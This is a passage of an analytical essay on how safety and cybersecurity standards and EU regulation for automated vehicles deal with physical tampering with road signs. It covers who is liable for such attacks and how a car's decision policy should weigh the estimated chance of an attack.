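Manufacturers deal with accidents and attacks under separate standards. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. A typical example is a camera that works as designed but misreads a muddy sign. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such errors, estimate how often they occur and improve the system until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not cybersecurity threats.

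ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks. Engineers list what an attacker might want to damage, work out possible routes of attack, and rate each one by its impact and feasibility. They don't need to estimate how often the same events would happen by chance.

A leaf that somebody has glued to a sign partly fits both standards but fully fits neither. The attacker hasn't broken into anything, and an ordinary leaf could cause the same error. The safety team may dismiss the attack as too rare, since they judge hazards by how often they occur. The security team may never consider it, since nobody has touched the car's computers. European law contains the same division. The Commission's 2022 regulation lists missed detections, rain and shadows under operational safety. Its section on cybersecurity requires protection from unauthorised access, which an attacker casting a shadow with a piece of cardboard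 doesn't need.

The safety team is probably better placed than the security team to handle these attacks. The regulation's definition of operational safety includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse" by other road users, and after nine years of published experiments with stickers, leaves and light, a manufacturer would struggle to call such attacks unforeseeable. But the safety team would have to use the security team's method and look for the worst position for a leaf, rather than estimate how often a leaf lands there.

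### Who answers for an event that could be either

If investigators can prove an attack, they can hold the attacker responsible. They usually can't prove a well-disguised one, which leaves only the manufacturer, the operator and perhaps the road authority to hold responsible. A manufacturer has an interest in suggesting sabotage, and an injured person cannot disprove it.

The Commission's 2022 regulation offers a way to avoid that dispute by defining an unreasonable risk as one that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. People read the altered sign correctly, so a crash caused by misreading it counts against the automated system, no matter who placed the leaf. But the test applies to the overall level of risk, so a vehicle that is easy to fool could still pass if it is safer in every other respect. The 2026 parking rules make the manufacturer solely responsible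 for compliance, even when other companies are involved.

If manufacturers had to pay for every disguised attack, they could respond by making cars stop at the slightest doubt, because courts notice crashes more than traffic jams. To prevent this, manufacturers would have to be responsible for needless stops as well.

Records would settle some cases. The 2022 regulation requires a vehicle to log every minimal risk manoeuvre and every request to a remote operator, along with the reason, time, position and software version. These entries are good evidence about stops, but a car that misreads a sign with high confidence and drives on without a collision triggers none of them, and the required data don't include camera images. Even with images, the cause may remain unclear. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summaries, Japan has warned that the root cause of an accident is hard to find when a single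 AI model does everything from perception to steering.

### Whether intent should affect the response

There is a good case that a system should ignore intent when it decides what to do, and leave that question to the people who investigate afterwards. Chow's rule uses a probability of error and two costs, and doesn't take motive into account. Two identical images must get the same response, because the system has no other information. A car that stops when it is unsure of a sign is protected against both mud and an attacker, without anyone having to determine which was responsible.

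The decisions also need very different amounts of evidence. In the first section's invented example, a misread sign with a leaf on it had a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of being an attack. If an attack would lead to a wrong action, that chance is far above the 0.5% that justifies a stop on a quiet street, though too low to accuse anyone. A system that waited for proof of an attack before responding would nearly always respond too late.

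The objection is that intent changes the consequences. Mud doesn't care how a car reacts, but an attacker may have planned for it. In the table above, a cross-check prevented 80% of mistakes. Suppose it prevents only 20% when an attacker has prepared for it, for example by faking the second source too. Let $q$ be the chance that a mistake, if there is one, comes from such an attacker. With a 1% chance of error, the cross-check costs

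$$1+1{,}000\times 0.01\times\big[0.2(1-q)+0.8q\big]=3+6q,$$

and asking a person costs 3.5. The cross-check is better if attacks are very rare. Once $q$ exceeds 1 in 12, the system should ask a person instead. The leaf's 1 in 11 is just enough to change the decision, assuming the attacker can't also mislead the person.

Intent matters in the same way when the attacker wants the car to stop. If the camera may just be dirty, the car should stop wherever is safest for traffic, but if someone may be trying to trap it, it should avoid stopping in an isolated place when it can safely drive on. In the obstacle example, the best policy over a month also depended on whether someone was adding triggers on purpose.

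A system doesn't need to establish intent before it acts, but it should still estimate the chance of an attack, because the estimate helps it predict which checks will work and what a stop will lead to. The estimate shouldn't be a separate test that the system has to pass before it may slow down.

Intent matters much more after the event, because it determines the repair. If mud splashed onto the sign by accident, a road crew only needs to clean it. If somebody put a leaf on the sign to fool the classifier, the operator should also inspect other signs nearby, search its fleet's images for the same pattern, and assume that the attacker will try again once engineers have retrained the classifier. The operator should save the images before anyone cleans the sign, since they may be the only evidence of whether it was an accident or an attack.
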